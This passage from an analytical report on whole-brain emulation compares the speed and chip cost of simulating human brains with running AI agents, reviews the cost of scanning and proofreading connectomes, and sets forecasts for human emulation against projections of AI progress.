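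Because short delays mostly occur between neighbouring neurons, *Routing brain traffic through the von Neumann bottleneck* (2021) proposes keeping each area of the cortex on one or a few machines. Machines with different areas could then exchange spikes much less often than machines sharing an area. Feng and colleagues' program instead sends the spikes that must arrive in the current step first, then uses spare time to send others early. With this and related changes to how machines exchange spikes, the simulation ran 59% to 262% faster than with standard communication methods.

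These methods become less effective as the number of chips grows. With 2 million chips, each would simulate 43,000 neurons. In the cortex, that is a patch well under a millimetre across, so many of its short connections would lead to other chips. When Feng and colleagues simulated half a brain, quadrupling the machines from 2,304 to 9,216 made the simulation 3.7 times faster. Doubling that number made it only another 1.5 times faster, because the program could no longer do all its communication while it was computing (speedups calculated here from their efficiency figures).

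A ceiling between 20 and 200 times human speed therefore seems reasonable for clusters of ordinary AI chips. But reaching even 20 times would take around a hundred times as many chips as the memo allots to an emulation.

### Speeds of the largest simulations

The best-known test at human scale comes from Fudan University in Shanghai, where Lu, Du and colleagues ran a network of 86 billion simple neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics chips (*Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, 2024). One second of brain activity took 65 seconds to compute when the neurons fired 7 times a second on average, 78.8 seconds at 15 and 118.8 seconds at 30. The often-quoted speed of about 1/120 of real time is for the highest firing rate.

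A brain that fired less would not run much faster on this system. This report's rough linear extrapolation from the two lower firing rates gives about 53 seconds of computing even for a silent brain. The delay of individual messages cannot explain the slowness, because each one-millisecond step of the simulation took 65 milliseconds of clock time, thousands of times longer than a message between chips. Lu and colleagues attribute the slowness to memory access, the volume of spikes, and an uneven distribution of neurons and synapses that gives some chips more work than others.

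Better software could probably improve on these speeds, so they are weak evidence for a permanent limit, but the memo's estimate is still far beyond anything achieved. An emulation running at five times human speed would be more than 300 times faster than the Fudan simulation, while using much more detailed neurons and time steps a tenth as long. The longer steps reduce accuracy. Over one simulated second, they changed the neurons' voltages by about 5% compared with very short steps, and the error tended to grow in longer runs.

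Feng and colleagues have since simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 machines with a total of 11.2 million processor cores. They report 2.4 × 10^16 operations a second and how well the program scales, but not how fast the simulation ran relative to real time. The simulated synapses never change, because the team judged the evidence on plasticity too weak to set its values across a whole brain. Keeping the synapses fixed let the program regenerate connections instead of storing them all. Izhikevich's program also did this in 2005.

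A mouse cortex is much smaller, but researchers have simulated one in far more detail. In 2025, the Allen Institute and Japanese collaborators used the supercomputer Fugaku to model 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, tracking ion flows and voltages within each cell. The Allen Institute's Anton Arkhipov told GeekWire that each neuron had hundreds of compartments and that one second of activity took no more than 32 seconds to compute. The full run used 145,728 machines, each simulating about 62 neurons. Supercomputers can therefore simulate detailed neurons at a tolerable speed, but only when each machine handles very few of them.

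*Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) reports a run of the macaque model mentioned above, which uses simpler neurons. The model represents 32 vision-related areas of the monkey's cortex with 4.13 million neurons and 24.2 billion synapses. It ran about 15 times slower than real time on 32 graphics chips.

The largest network that Golosio and colleagues simulated had 230 million neurons and ran on 1,024 chips. They estimated the memory and set-up time for larger networks by building a few chips' share of each one, without simulating any activity. Futurism's *Computer Brain* describes this work as a demonstration that a network with as many neurons as the human cortex could run on JUPITER, a European supercomputer that the largest run did not use. JUPITER may well be able to hold such a network, but these tests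 don't show how fast the network would run.

### Hardware that beats real time

Simulations of small networks have run faster than a brain. The cortex model in Senk and colleagues' comparison represents the tissue under one square millimetre of surface, with roughly 100,000 simple neurons. When researchers introduced it in 2014, one second of its activity took several minutes to compute. In 2019 *Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware* reported running it in real time on SpiNNaker, a machine made of many small low-power processors. In 2021 *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density*, by Kurth, Senk and colleagues, reported running it faster than real time on a conventional machine.

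The fastest digital simulation in Senk and colleagues' comparison ran at 20 times real time. A team achieved this in 2023 with 35 boards of programmable circuits, on which each simulation step takes 5 microseconds. Engineers can wire such circuits specifically to simulate neurons and pass spikes between them, which avoids much of the overhead of general-purpose chips. Senk and colleagues think newer manufacturing could bring similar designs to 100 times real time, but that conventional processors would struggle to exceed 10 times without much better algorithms.

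The table collects the measured speeds.

| Simulation | Neurons | Hardware | Speed factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain, Lu and colleagues | 86 billion, simple | 14,012 graphics chips | 1/65 to 1/119 |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku | 9 million, detailed | 145,728 machines | 1/32 |
| Macaque visual areas, Golosio and colleagues | 4.13 million, simple | 32 graphics chips | 1/15 |
| Square millimetre of cortex | about 100,000, simple | 1 graphics chip | 3.7 |
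| Square millimetre of cortex | about 100,000, simple | 35 programmable boards | 20 |

The fastest system in the table has about 2,900 neurons per board. At that density, a human brain would need 30 million boards (calculated here), and spikes would have to travel much farther between them. Also, none of the networks in these runs learn. Senk and colleagues warn that long-term plasticity would make even the small model slower than their figures suggest.

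An emulation that runs in real time on average can also fall behind at moments. The SpiNNaker paper distinguishes a simulation that keeps up on average from one that finishes every step on time, including steps with a sudden burst of spikes. An emulation living in a simulated world would not notice a delay, because that whole world could pause with it. An emulation that controlled a robot or spoke with people outside it would need hardware fast enough for the worst bursts.

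Analogue chips avoid time steps. In BrainScaleS, a system developed at Heidelberg University, every neuron has its own small circuit, whose voltage changes as a real neuron's does but, according to Senk and colleagues, 10,000 times as fast. This is the best evidence that electronics can imitate neurons at speeds approaching Hanson's. But so far, only a reduced version of the square millimetre of cortex fits on a BrainScaleS wafer.

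Scaling BrainScaleS up to emulate a human brain would take a lot of power. It uses about 12 billionths of a joule each time a spike reaches a synapse. If each of the brain's 170 trillion synapses received one spike a second, the emulation would need 2 megawatts at human speed and 20 gigawatts at 10,000 times human speed, about as much as twenty large nuclear reactors produce. These totals are this report's own calculation and assume that the energy per spike stays the same. The brain itself runs on 20 watts. Future chips will surely use less energy, but an emulation that ran thousands of times faster than a person would need very large improvements in efficiency as well as speed.

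### Compared with a language model

Language models already write much faster than people. A model that produces 100 tokens a second, an ordinary rate for a commercial service, writes about 4,000 words a minute, while people speak at around 150. By the 2026 memo's figures, a 2,000-word document takes about 3,000 tokens, or 30 seconds at this rate. If a person needs three hours to write the same document, an emulation would have to run at 360 times human speed to finish as quickly as the model.

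That comparison overstates the model's speed, because models that reason usually write long private notes before they answer. If the notes are ten times as long as the document, the whole task takes five and a half minutes, and an emulation could match it at about 33 times human speed. A large cluster might reach that speed, but it is well above the one to three times human speed that 20,000 H100s seem to allow.

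Reading gives language models a larger advantage. All the words of a document already exist, so a model can process many of them at once. It can usually take in a 100,000-word book within about a minute. A person reading 250 words a minute needs nearly seven hours. An emulation running at five times human speed would need 80 minutes, because it would have to move its simulated eyes along one line after another.

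The difference in writing speed comes partly from the number of steps that have to happen in order. To produce one token, Llama 3.1 405B passes data through 126 layers, each of which needs the previous layer's result. That is 189 layers per word, at one and a half tokens per word. An emulation speaking 150 words a minute goes through 4,000 time steps per word, about 21 times as many (calculated here). Each of those steps also involves thousands of chips, while the model's layers run on a small group of closely linked chips.

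Faster connections between chips would help both emulations and AI models. But the only way to reduce an emulation's steps per word is to use a coarser model of the brain, which may make the emulation less faithful. AI developers have more freedom because they can train a network with fewer layers, or one that predicts several tokens at a time, and keep the change if the answers are still good.

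## How many emulations could run, and what their work would cost

An emulation needs roughly 20,000 H100-equivalents, mainly because storing its synapses takes the memory of that many chips. The number that could run at once therefore depends on how many AI chips exist and how many of them people would divert from other uses.

### How many the world's chips could run

The research institute Epoch AI, in *Largest AI Data Center* (2026), estimates that 20.2 million H100-equivalents were operating worldwide on 31 March 2026. The table divides that stock by three possible requirements. The lowest assumes that an emulation's makers can safely delete 71% of its synapses, the central one 43%, and the highest none. (All the populations, prices and ratios below are calculated here, unless the text gives a source.)

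| Share of the world's AI chips | 10,000 chips each | 20,000 chips each | 56,000 chips each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 10 | 3 |
| 10% | 202 | 101 | 36 |
| All | 2,020 | 1,010 | 360 |

In the central case, all the AI chips in the world could run about 1,000 emulations, with none left for other AI. With 1% of the chips, about ten could run.

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* page estimates that computing capacity is growing 2.6-fold a year. At that rate there would be about 41 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 and 108 million a year later, enough for 5,400 emulations if they used all of them, or 54 if they used 1%. The 2026 memo that supplied the figure of 20,000 chips per emulation used an older forecast of 40 million and 100 million, which is close to these projections.

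These counts are rough. Most estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* data could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. A bigger problem is that Epoch's H100-equivalent measures 8-bit arithmetic, whereas an emulation mostly needs memory. The older A100 chip usually has as much memory as an H100 but counts as a third of one. The H200 counts as one H100, although Epoch AI lists it with 76% more memory. Existing chips might therefore hold somewhat more emulations than the table shows. Counting by memory speed gives a similar total. The chips shipped since 2022 can together move 70 million terabytes a second, according to Epoch AI, which is as much as about 23 million H100s could move.

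An emulation's chips must also be close together, because they exchange spikes at least every few simulated milliseconds, so chips scattered among many small sites could not run one. Epoch AI expected the largest single site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, to reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, enough for 55 emulations. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI's whole fleet had 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, enough for 85.

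### The price of a subjective hour

At the memo's assumed cloud price of $2 per chip per hour, 20,000 chips cost $40,000 an hour. A subjective hour, meaning an hour as the emulation experiences it, therefore costs $40,000 if the emulation runs at human speed and $8,000 if it runs at five times that speed on the same chips.

The $2 looks about right given what data centres cost to build. Epoch AI puts the New Carlisle site, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, at $35 billion for the equivalent of 700,000 H100s, or $50,000 per H100. Spread over four years of constant use, that is $1.43 an hour. Each H100-equivalent there draws about 1.6 kilowatts, which adds 13 cents an hour at an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. An owner who never left the chips idle would pay about $31,000 an hour per emulation instead of $40,000, including the $1 billion spent upfront to build its share of the site. The emulation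 would draw 31 megawatts, about 1.6 million times as much as a brain.

An emulation's memory needs determine how many chips it requires, so running it faster lowers the price of each subjective hour by using arithmetic circuits that would otherwise be idle. Once the chips are busy, going faster requires more of them, and delays between chips raise that price. The next table applies the $2 price to the speeds estimated earlier for clusters whose chips exchange spikes once per simulated millisecond. The row for five times human speed is the memo's upper limit, which leaves out the time needed to access synapses in memory.

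| Speed | Chips | Price per clock hour | Price per subjective hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| 2.8 | 20,000 | $40,000 | $14,000 |
| 5 | 20,000 | $40,000 | $8,000 |
| 25 | 200,000 | $400,000 | $16,000 |
| 118 | 2 million | $4 million | $34,000 |

Hanson expected an hour of thought to cost the same over a huge range of speeds. On these figures, the cost is nearly constant between 2.8 and 25 times human speed. At 118 times human speed, the cost has doubled and the emulation occupies a tenth of the world's AI chips.

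Emulations cost much less to store than to run. Storing 3 petabytes in the cloud for a month costs $60,000, as much as running an emulation for an hour and a half. An owner with enough chips to run ten emulations could keep a hundred people in storage and run whichever ten the work required.

### Compared with a skilled worker

A senior knowledge worker costs about $200 an hour, according to the memo. An emulated one would cost 40 times as much per hour of work if it ran at five times human speed, and 200 times as much if it ran at human speed.

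Those ratios hold only if an emulation works every subjective hour. Someone who works 2,000 hours a year spends the other 6,760 on sleep, meals and everything else. An emulation that lived the same way would occupy its chips the whole time, so each hour of work would cost 4.4 times as much. Short-lived copies of a rested emulation would avoid this extra cost, but an emulation that has to keep learning may need sleep.

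However, the $200 hourly wage applies only when an employer can find someone to hire. If only one engineer understands a particular reactor, an employer can't hire a second one this year at any salary, and a copy might be worth far more than the engineer's wage. Copying also saves the cost of training, but the saving hardly matters at these prices. An emulation that cost $1 million to train would cost another $1 million to run for its first 25 hours.

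### Compared with AI on the same chips

According to the memo, 20,000 H100s could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 instances of a frontier AI model, at 8 to 16 chips each. That count greatly understates AI capacity, because each instance can serve many users from one shared set of weights.

A better figure comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and hardware. It replays recorded work by coding agents and measures how many agents a system can serve at once without falling below a set speed. In the first results, reported by Forkast, Nvidia's GB300 system served 91,507 agents per megawatt at 20 tokens a second each. That was about 20 times as many as the older H200, which implies roughly 4,600 per megawatt for the H200. Twenty thousand H200s draw 14 megawatts, so they could serve about 64,000 agents, or more if the benchmark's megawatts include the rest of the system. H100s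 have less memory and would serve fewer.

The chips for one emulation, which might think at one to five times human speed, could instead serve tens of thousands of agents that each write 20 tokens a second. That is about 800 words a minute, or about five times the speed of speech.

The number of agents doesn't measure how good their work is. If a task is beyond the model, 64,000 agents may all fail at it in similar ways. The number also depends heavily on which model they run, since a larger one would need more chips per agent.

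At the memo's price of $10 to $30 per million tokens for frontier models, a 2,000-word document costs 3 to 9 cents, or 33 cents to $1 if the model first writes private notes ten times as long. The same document costs $600 from a person who needs three hours, and between $24,000 and $120,000 from an emulation.

These prices leave out the text the model has to read beforehand and the time someone spends checking the result. At these prices, a human already costs hundreds of times more than AI for this kind of work, so people who still hire humans must be paying for something else, and emulations might offer some of that too. But the AI price is falling quickly. Epoch AI finds that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance with a language model has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. It also reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold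 in a year when raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### What could make emulations affordable

**Cheaper memory** would help most directly, but prices have risen recently. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, which is fast, expensive and made almost entirely by three companies. *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs* (Somala, 2026) reports that high-bandwidth memory's share of spending on chip components rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. According to Epoch AI, demand exceeded supply and prices jumped in early 2026. Anyone building hardware for emulations would compete with AI companies for the same memory.

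Switching to cheaper memory that is much slower than an H100's would push the emulation below human speed. In the detailed brain model without learning, each spike at a synapse moves four times as many bytes as the synapse occupies in memory. At one spike a second, the chips must move data equal to four times the contents of their memory every second. An H100 could in theory move about 37 times the contents of its memory each second, but only 4 to 11 times when it has to fetch data from scattered places.

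Emulations would not be cheap even if memory were free, because the arithmetic would still need the equivalent of 5,000 to 9,000 H100s. The price per clock hour would fall by a factor of two to four. Running faster would also no longer be a bargain, because there would be no idle circuits to use.

Chips designed for brain simulation could leave out tensor cores, which the simulation can't use. This would save little, because Somala puts the whole processor at only about 13% of component spending. A large buyer might save more by ordering its own design. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon pays $4,000 for each Trainium2, its own AI chip, or about $6,000 per H100-equivalent, compared with $25,000 for an H100 from Nvidia. Epoch AI is less confident in its Trainium estimates than in those for any other chip. The buyer would also still have to pay for buildings, networks and power.

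**A simpler model** is the third possibility, but it would have to store less data per synapse as well as simplify the neurons. Schons estimates that even with the simplest neurons, a human brain would need 20,000 graphics chips, which would spend most of their time moving data. Carlsmith's sources suggest that a synapse's strength carries at most about 5 bits of information. If a model stored only those 5 bits and a 4-byte record of where each synapse connects, 170 trillion synapses would fit on about 9,800 H100s without any pruning. Most of that memory would hold the connection records. Deleting 71% of the synapses as well would reduce the total to about 2,800 chips, a seventh of the central estimate. However, the emulation's synapses would be fixed, with no room for the values that learning needs, and somebody would have to show that the person had survived the simplification.

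Developers could also try distillation, which means training an ordinary neural network to imitate the emulation. According to the memo, this might work well for the next few seconds of behaviour but probably would not capture how someone's beliefs and memories develop over months. Developers might have to run the original emulation for years of subjective time to produce training data on those longer-term changes. Each subjective year would cost $70 million at five times human speed and $350 million at human speed.

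### If emulations became a hundred times cheaper

If an emulation needed only 200 H100-equivalents for everything, including memory, arithmetic and communication, it would cost $400 per clock hour. At human speed, that is twice the senior worker's $200, but at five times human speed, a subjective hour would cost $80. At that price, employers would have a reason to copy skilled people in large numbers, as Hanson describes. The table compares how many of these emulations could run on the March 2026 stock with how many AI agents the same chips could serve at the H200's rate.

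| Share of the world's AI chips | Emulations at 20,000 chips each | Emulations at 200 chips each | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 1,010 | 650,000 |
| 10% | 101 | 10,100 | 6.5 million |
| All | 1,010 | 101,000 | 65 million |

A hundred thousand emulated experts would be a substantial workforce, but there would be about 640 AI agents for each of them if half the chips ran emulations and half ran AI agents.

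This case is also more favourable than it looks, because a simpler model could hardly provide the whole hundredfold saving. Two hundred H100s have 16 terabytes of memory, which is less than one bit for each of the brain's synapses. The frozen, heavily pruned model above saves a factor of seven, so cheaper hardware would have to provide another factor of about 14. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that the performance per dollar of AI chips has doubled roughly every two and a half years. At that pace, a factor of 14 would take nine or ten years, and a hundredfold improvement from hardware alone would take about 17, provided memory improves as quickly as processing.

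Cheaper chips would also make AI cheaper to run, so they wouldn't narrow the gap between the two, but simpler emulations would. If chips became 14 times cheaper and emulations seven times simpler, the money needed to run one emulation could pay for about 9,000 AI agents, down from 64,000 today.

### A few dozen exceptional people

A defender of emulation can answer that the price per hour is the wrong measure when a buyer wants particular people and has little time. Thirty emulations would need 600,000 chips, most of those at the New Carlisle site, and would cost $10.5 billion a year at $2 per chip-hour. A rich government or a large AI company could afford that. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic alone was spending on computing at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. At three times human speed, thirty outstanding scientists would do three years of thinking in one,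 which might matter a great deal in an emergency.

This is the best economic case for early emulations, and most of the arithmetic above doesn't undermine it. It depends much less on copying than the original argument did, because the buyer is paying for speed and for the abilities of particular people.

The thirty could instead stay biological, avoid a scan that destroys the brain, and use the same 600,000 chips to run AI agents. At the H200's rate, they would have about 1.9 million agents, or 64,000 each. They would give up the threefold speed and the chance to be copied, so emulation would be the better use of the chips only if speed and copying helped the project more than the agents' work would.

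## When human emulations could arrive, compared with AI

Thirty emulated scientists could help in an emergency only if emulation already worked when the emergency began. To make even one, researchers would have to scan a whole human brain in enough detail to see its synapses. The largest piece of human cortex they have imaged in that detail is about a millionth of a brain.

### The size of the scan

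The largest human sample imaged at synapse resolution is roughly one cubic millimetre of cortex, about a millionth of the brain's 1,200 to 1,400 cubic centimetres. Schons notes that nobody has yet proofread samples of this size from larger brains, so modellers generally can't use them.

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated what it would take to map a mouse brain, which has 70 million neurons in about 500 cubic millimetres. According to Schons's summary, 20 electron microscopes would have to run for about five years, producing 500 petabytes of images. A human brain is at least 2,400 times larger, so mapping it the same way would take at least 240,000 microscope-years and produce at least 1.2 million petabytes (calculated here). The finished emulation would need only 3 to 5 petabytes, because it stores the wiring, not the images.

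Imaging would be a small part of the cost. The Wellcome estimate for a mouse brain was $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for proofreading the result. E11 Bio (2024), a nonprofit research organisation, lists a further $800 million for aligning the images and tracing the neurons, which makes proofreading 86–95% of the total.

Proofreading takes so long because tracing software breaks single neurons into fragments and joins separate neurons that only touch. According to Schons, a person needs 20 to 30 minutes to correct a fruit fly neuron and can need 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, which has many more branches. E11 Bio (2025) describes a study in which about 1,500 mouse neurons took over a million manual corrections, or roughly 700 each. Schons estimates that proofreading costs about $1,000 per rodent neuron. At that rate, proofreading the 86 billion neurons in a human brain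 would cost about $86 trillion.

### Cheaper ways to scan and trace

Mapping small brains with **electron microscopy** has become far cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that each neuron cost $16,500 in the first worm connectome and about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish, thanks to faster microscopes and AI that traces neurons. Larger brains are harder to map, partly because the slices are so thin that technicians lose or damage some, which breaks the map into disconnected pieces. E11 Bio, which is developing a rival method, says nobody has traced neurons through even one millimetre of sliced tissue in all three dimensions.

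**Expansion microscopy** replaces the electron microscope with a much cheaper light microscope, which can't distinguish details closer together than about 200 nanometres. Swelling the tissue 20-fold in every direction moves details from 10 nanometres apart to 200, far enough for the light microscope to distinguish them. But the tissue's volume grows 8,000-fold, so a human brain would become nearly ten cubic metres of gel.

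**X-ray imaging** uses the intense beam from a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator. X-rays pass through thick tissue, so technicians need to cut far fewer slices. But X-ray imaging can distinguish very few of the labels that mark proteins, so a scan mainly shows the shapes of neurons.

**Protein barcodes** make neurons easier to tell apart. In E11 Bio's method, each neuron makes its own random combination of proteins, which appears under the microscope as a distinctive colour. Software can then match two fragments of a neuron even when the tissue between them is missing. Applying this to a particular person would be awkward because the neurons have to make the proteins while they are alive, so doctors would presumably have to deliver new genes throughout the person's brain before death.

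**PATHFINDER**, which Google Research released in 2025, is an AI system that learned what real neurons look like from thousands of examples that people had checked. When tracing software proposes to join two fragments, PATHFINDER scores whether the result is plausible. According to Schons, it reduces human proofreading about 80-fold, which would bring the Wellcome figure for a mouse down to $90–260 million. Schons gives its speed as 67,200 cubic microns of tissue per hour. At that rate, proofreading a human brain would still take 18 billion hours, so the method would have to become much faster or need hardly any human help. (Both results are calculated here.)

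Schons thinks expansion, barcodes and PATHFINDER together could produce a mouse connectome in about five years for $100 million, although later in the same essay he puts the cost of the first one in the low hundreds of millions. Multiplying the mouse cost by 1,000 for a human gives about $100 billion for the first brain and tens of billions for each one after that. To map a human brain for $1 billion, the whole process would have to cost one cent per neuron.

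### No mouse connectome yet

In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a map of the complete male fruit fly nervous system, the largest brain map at the time. A mouse brain has about 420 times as many neurons as that map, and a human brain about 500,000 times as many.

The best mouse data cover small pieces of the brain. One map covers a cubic millimetre and includes more than half a billion connections (Princeton University, 2025). Researchers recorded the tissue's activity while the mouse watched short videos, then scanned it, so the map links structure to function. Google's *Mouse brain research is helping us better understand human minds* describes a joint project with Harvard and Princeton to map the hippocampus, which is 2–3% of a mouse brain.

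Funding for brain mapping has been unsteady. The Transmitter's *Multisite connectome teams lose federal funding as result of Harvard cuts* reports that two Harvard-led teams lost federal money for imaging ten cubic millimetres of mouse brain, which was meant to prove that the methods could scale up to a whole mouse. Davi Bock's laboratory took the 21 million images behind the first complete map of an adult fly's brain. He is not planning a larger map and will use new funding for smaller projects that other biologists request, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026).

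The US government's BRAIN CONNECTS programme still aims to map a whole mouse brain. Schons says it plans to scan about a thirtieth of one by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete wiring diagram by 2033. The programme also includes a human brain map, but NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience* says this map will have a lower resolution, so it won't provide the wiring diagram an emulation would need.

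### Dalrymple's 600,000 microscopes

David Dalrymple's plan, the one that relies on measuring membranes and their proteins, uses expansion microscopy. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, he works out the cost of the microscopes:

1. The brain and spinal cord occupy about 1,400 cubic centimetres.
2. Swelling the tissue 11-fold in each direction multiplies its volume by 1,331, to about 1.9 cubic metres.
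3. A light-sheet microscope, which illuminates one thin layer at a time, covers about 10,000 cubic microns a second, or 10^−14 cubic metres.
4. Imaging everything therefore takes 1.9 × 10^14 microscope-seconds, which is 6 million years for one microscope.
5. Finishing in ten years requires about 600,000 microscopes.
6. At $200,000 each, they cost $120 billion.

Research and staff would cost extra, and the discussion mentions a total of about $500 billion and 15 years. At one microscope per square metre, the scanning floor would be about as large as Tesla's Nevada factory.

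Mass production would reduce the price. One participant suggests that each doubling of the number built might cut the cost per microscope by 20%. If manufacturers have already made 5,000 similar instruments (an assumption for illustration), the next 600,000 would cost about $37 billion instead of $120 billion.

Dalrymple also estimated the cost of an X-ray scan of the same expanded tissue. He assumed that engineers could make today's X-ray imaging ten times faster. One beamline, the station where a synchrotron's beam reaches the sample, would then need about 3,000 years. Three hundred beamlines at $10 million each could finish in ten years, for $3 billion. Logan Collins, who studies brain imaging, had estimated that a synchrotron could scan a human brain in about one year, which is 3,000 times faster than Dalrymple's figure for one beamline. Dalrymple attributes about a factor of ten to Collins's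 coarser resolution and suspects that the rest comes from optimism about how far synchrotrons can improve.

The next table shows these figures alongside one from a slide by Collins and one from the 2026 memo that estimated 20,000 chips per emulation.

| Scan | Equipment | Equipment cost | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expansion and light, Dalrymple | 600,000 microscopes for 10 years | $120 billion | Labels can identify enough proteins |
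| Electron microscopy, Collins | 100,000 microscopes for 6 years | $100 billion | Shape is enough |
| Expansion and X-rays, Dalrymple | 300 beamlines for 10 years | $3 billion | Shape is enough, and imaging gets 10 times faster |
| Expansion and light, 2026 memo | 16,000 microscopes for 1 year | $4 billion | Fast microscopes achieve a finer resolution |

The two estimates for imaging expanded tissue with light differ mostly in the microscope speed they assume. The memo assumes a microscope that images about 10 million cubic microns of expanded tissue a second (calculated here from its figures), a thousand times as much as Dalrymple's. Microscopes that fast exist, but their resolution is still too coarse to trace every neuron.

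Both estimates also cover only one pass over the tissue. A microscope can record about five labels at once, and Dalrymple expects dozens of proteins to matter. Imaging fifty proteins would take ten passes and raise the memo's $4 billion to $40 billion, and the tissue would have to survive the repeated washing and staining. Existing methods reach about 20 labels.

Collins, Huffman and Koene (2024) compared electron and expansion microscopy in *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics*. They concluded that mouse connectomes could soon be feasible but that human ones are a more distant goal.

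### Four forecasts

Forecasts for the first human emulation range from before 2040 to the end of the century, partly because they have different conditions.

| Forecast | Date | Basis | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Before about 2050 | Trends in computer prices | Modelling neurons' electrical behaviour is enough |
| Sandberg, 2014 | Median 2064 | 100,000 random scenarios | Emulation turns out to be possible |
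| Dalrymple, 2023 | Before 2040 | An engineering plan | Unlimited funding |
| Schons, 2026 | Late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later | Interviews and trends | A small animal works first; the human brain is generic |

Sandberg and Bostrom based their date almost entirely on hardware. Under their projected trend for ordinary computers, the processing power needed to model voltages and ion channels would still cost $1 billion in 2049, so their date of "before mid-century" depends on a very large budget. They named computing power and money for scanning facilities as the most likely obstacles.

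The 2014 forecast comes from *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg 2014), which runs a calculation many times with randomly chosen inputs. These inputs include how much detail an emulation needs, a hardware budget between $1 million and $1 billion, a future trend in computer prices, and a date within 30 years for the start of serious scanning research. In the model, scanning then takes about ten years, as the Human Genome Project did, while the time needed to turn scans into working models varies much more. Emulation arrives once hardware, scanning and neuroscience are all ready.

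Among the successful scenarios, only 2.4% reached emulation before 2040, a quarter by 2053, half by 2064 and three-quarters by 2080. In 20% of all scenarios, computers never became good enough, so the model's overall chance of emulation by 2064 is about 40% (calculated here). That figure doesn't account for the possibility that emulation fails for some other reason.

The results depend heavily on the assumed computing trend. Using an older set of price data moved the median to 2059, but 51% of scenarios had no emulation. Using a simple exponential trend moved the median to 2115. Sandberg warned that the inputs were mostly his own guesses and that readers should be very skeptical of the predictions.

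Dalrymple was assessing a plan, not predicting when uploads will arrive. He called it the first concrete plan he had seen that "might work" to produce uploads before 2040. Imaging would take ten of the 17 years between 2023 and 2040, leaving seven to learn to label the proteins, build the factories and turn the data into a model. The schedule is tight and nobody has provided the unlimited funding, so the date is probably out of reach by now without very powerful AI.

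Schons estimates that a well-validated emulation of an animal with under a million neurons, such as a fruit fly, could arrive in three to eight years for about $100 million. If it succeeds, the first convincing mouse emulation might follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human emulation by the late 2040s for tens of billions. Schons calls these budgets and dates optimistic. The costs could easily be ten times higher, and the human emulation could arrive 20 to 50 years later, between the late 2060s and the late 2090s.

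His cost estimate also depends on scanning getting cheaper. At current equipment prices, the first human connectome alone would cost about $100 billion by Schons's extrapolation, more than his budget for the whole emulation.

Recording enough brain activity to set the model's parameter values is another problem. The best equipment can take about 20 million measurements a second, by following a million mouse neurons 20 times a second. Schons's target for a human brain is 17.2 trillion measurements a second. Electrodes in the 1980s took about a thousand a second, so at the same rate of improvement, reaching the target would take roughly another 55 years (calculated here). He therefore expects researchers to infer activity from the brain's structure and proteins, which he calls a speculative and surprisingly underexplored approach.

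Even if all this works, Schons expects the first human emulation to be a generic one that combines data from many brains. A trusted engineer who wanted to be copied would have to wait longer, and Schons gives no date for that.

### AI in late 2026

AI is advancing much faster than this. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks and that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

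If that continued, models would complete tasks that take a person a working year, about 2,000 hours, by the autumn of 2028. If each doubling took a full year, they would do so in early 2033. (Both dates are calculated here.) This would not necessarily be AGI, because METR's tasks are largely software work and the 27-hour figure is for tasks with checkable answers, at a 50% success rate. But the trend would have to slow enormously for AGI to arrive after the late 2040s.

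Some forecasters expect much slower progress. The Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting competitions, when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). The panel answered in April and May, before METR's latest measurements. The survey's milestone is also more demanding than AGI as defined here.

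The panel's median dates for AI, 2047 and 2050, are close to Schons's late 2040s for emulation, but Schons's date is optimistic and could slip by decades. The panel's medians are also 14 to 17 years earlier than Sandberg's 2064 for emulation. For emulation to come first, AI would probably have to arrive later than this relatively cautious panel expects, or emulation much earlier than emulation researchers expect.

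### What AI could speed up

If AGI comes first, it might make emulation arrive sooner. Dalrymple ranks the tasks involved by how soon AI could take them over. Deep learning was already speeding up neuron tracing in 2017. He expects AI to help next with predicting a brain's activity from its connectome, then with aiming microscopes selectively so that they collect less data, and later with designing the microscopes. He thinks the hardest tasks to automate would be running the factories that build the microscopes and maintaining hundreds of thousands of machines.

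Other participants in that discussion add a problem that is harder to define. When a model's behaviour differs from that of the living tissue, the fault may be in the simulation, the scan or the experiment, or the model may lack a mechanism nobody has thought to measure. AI assistants could check the first three quickly, but finding a missing mechanism may need new experiments, some of which take a fixed amount of time.

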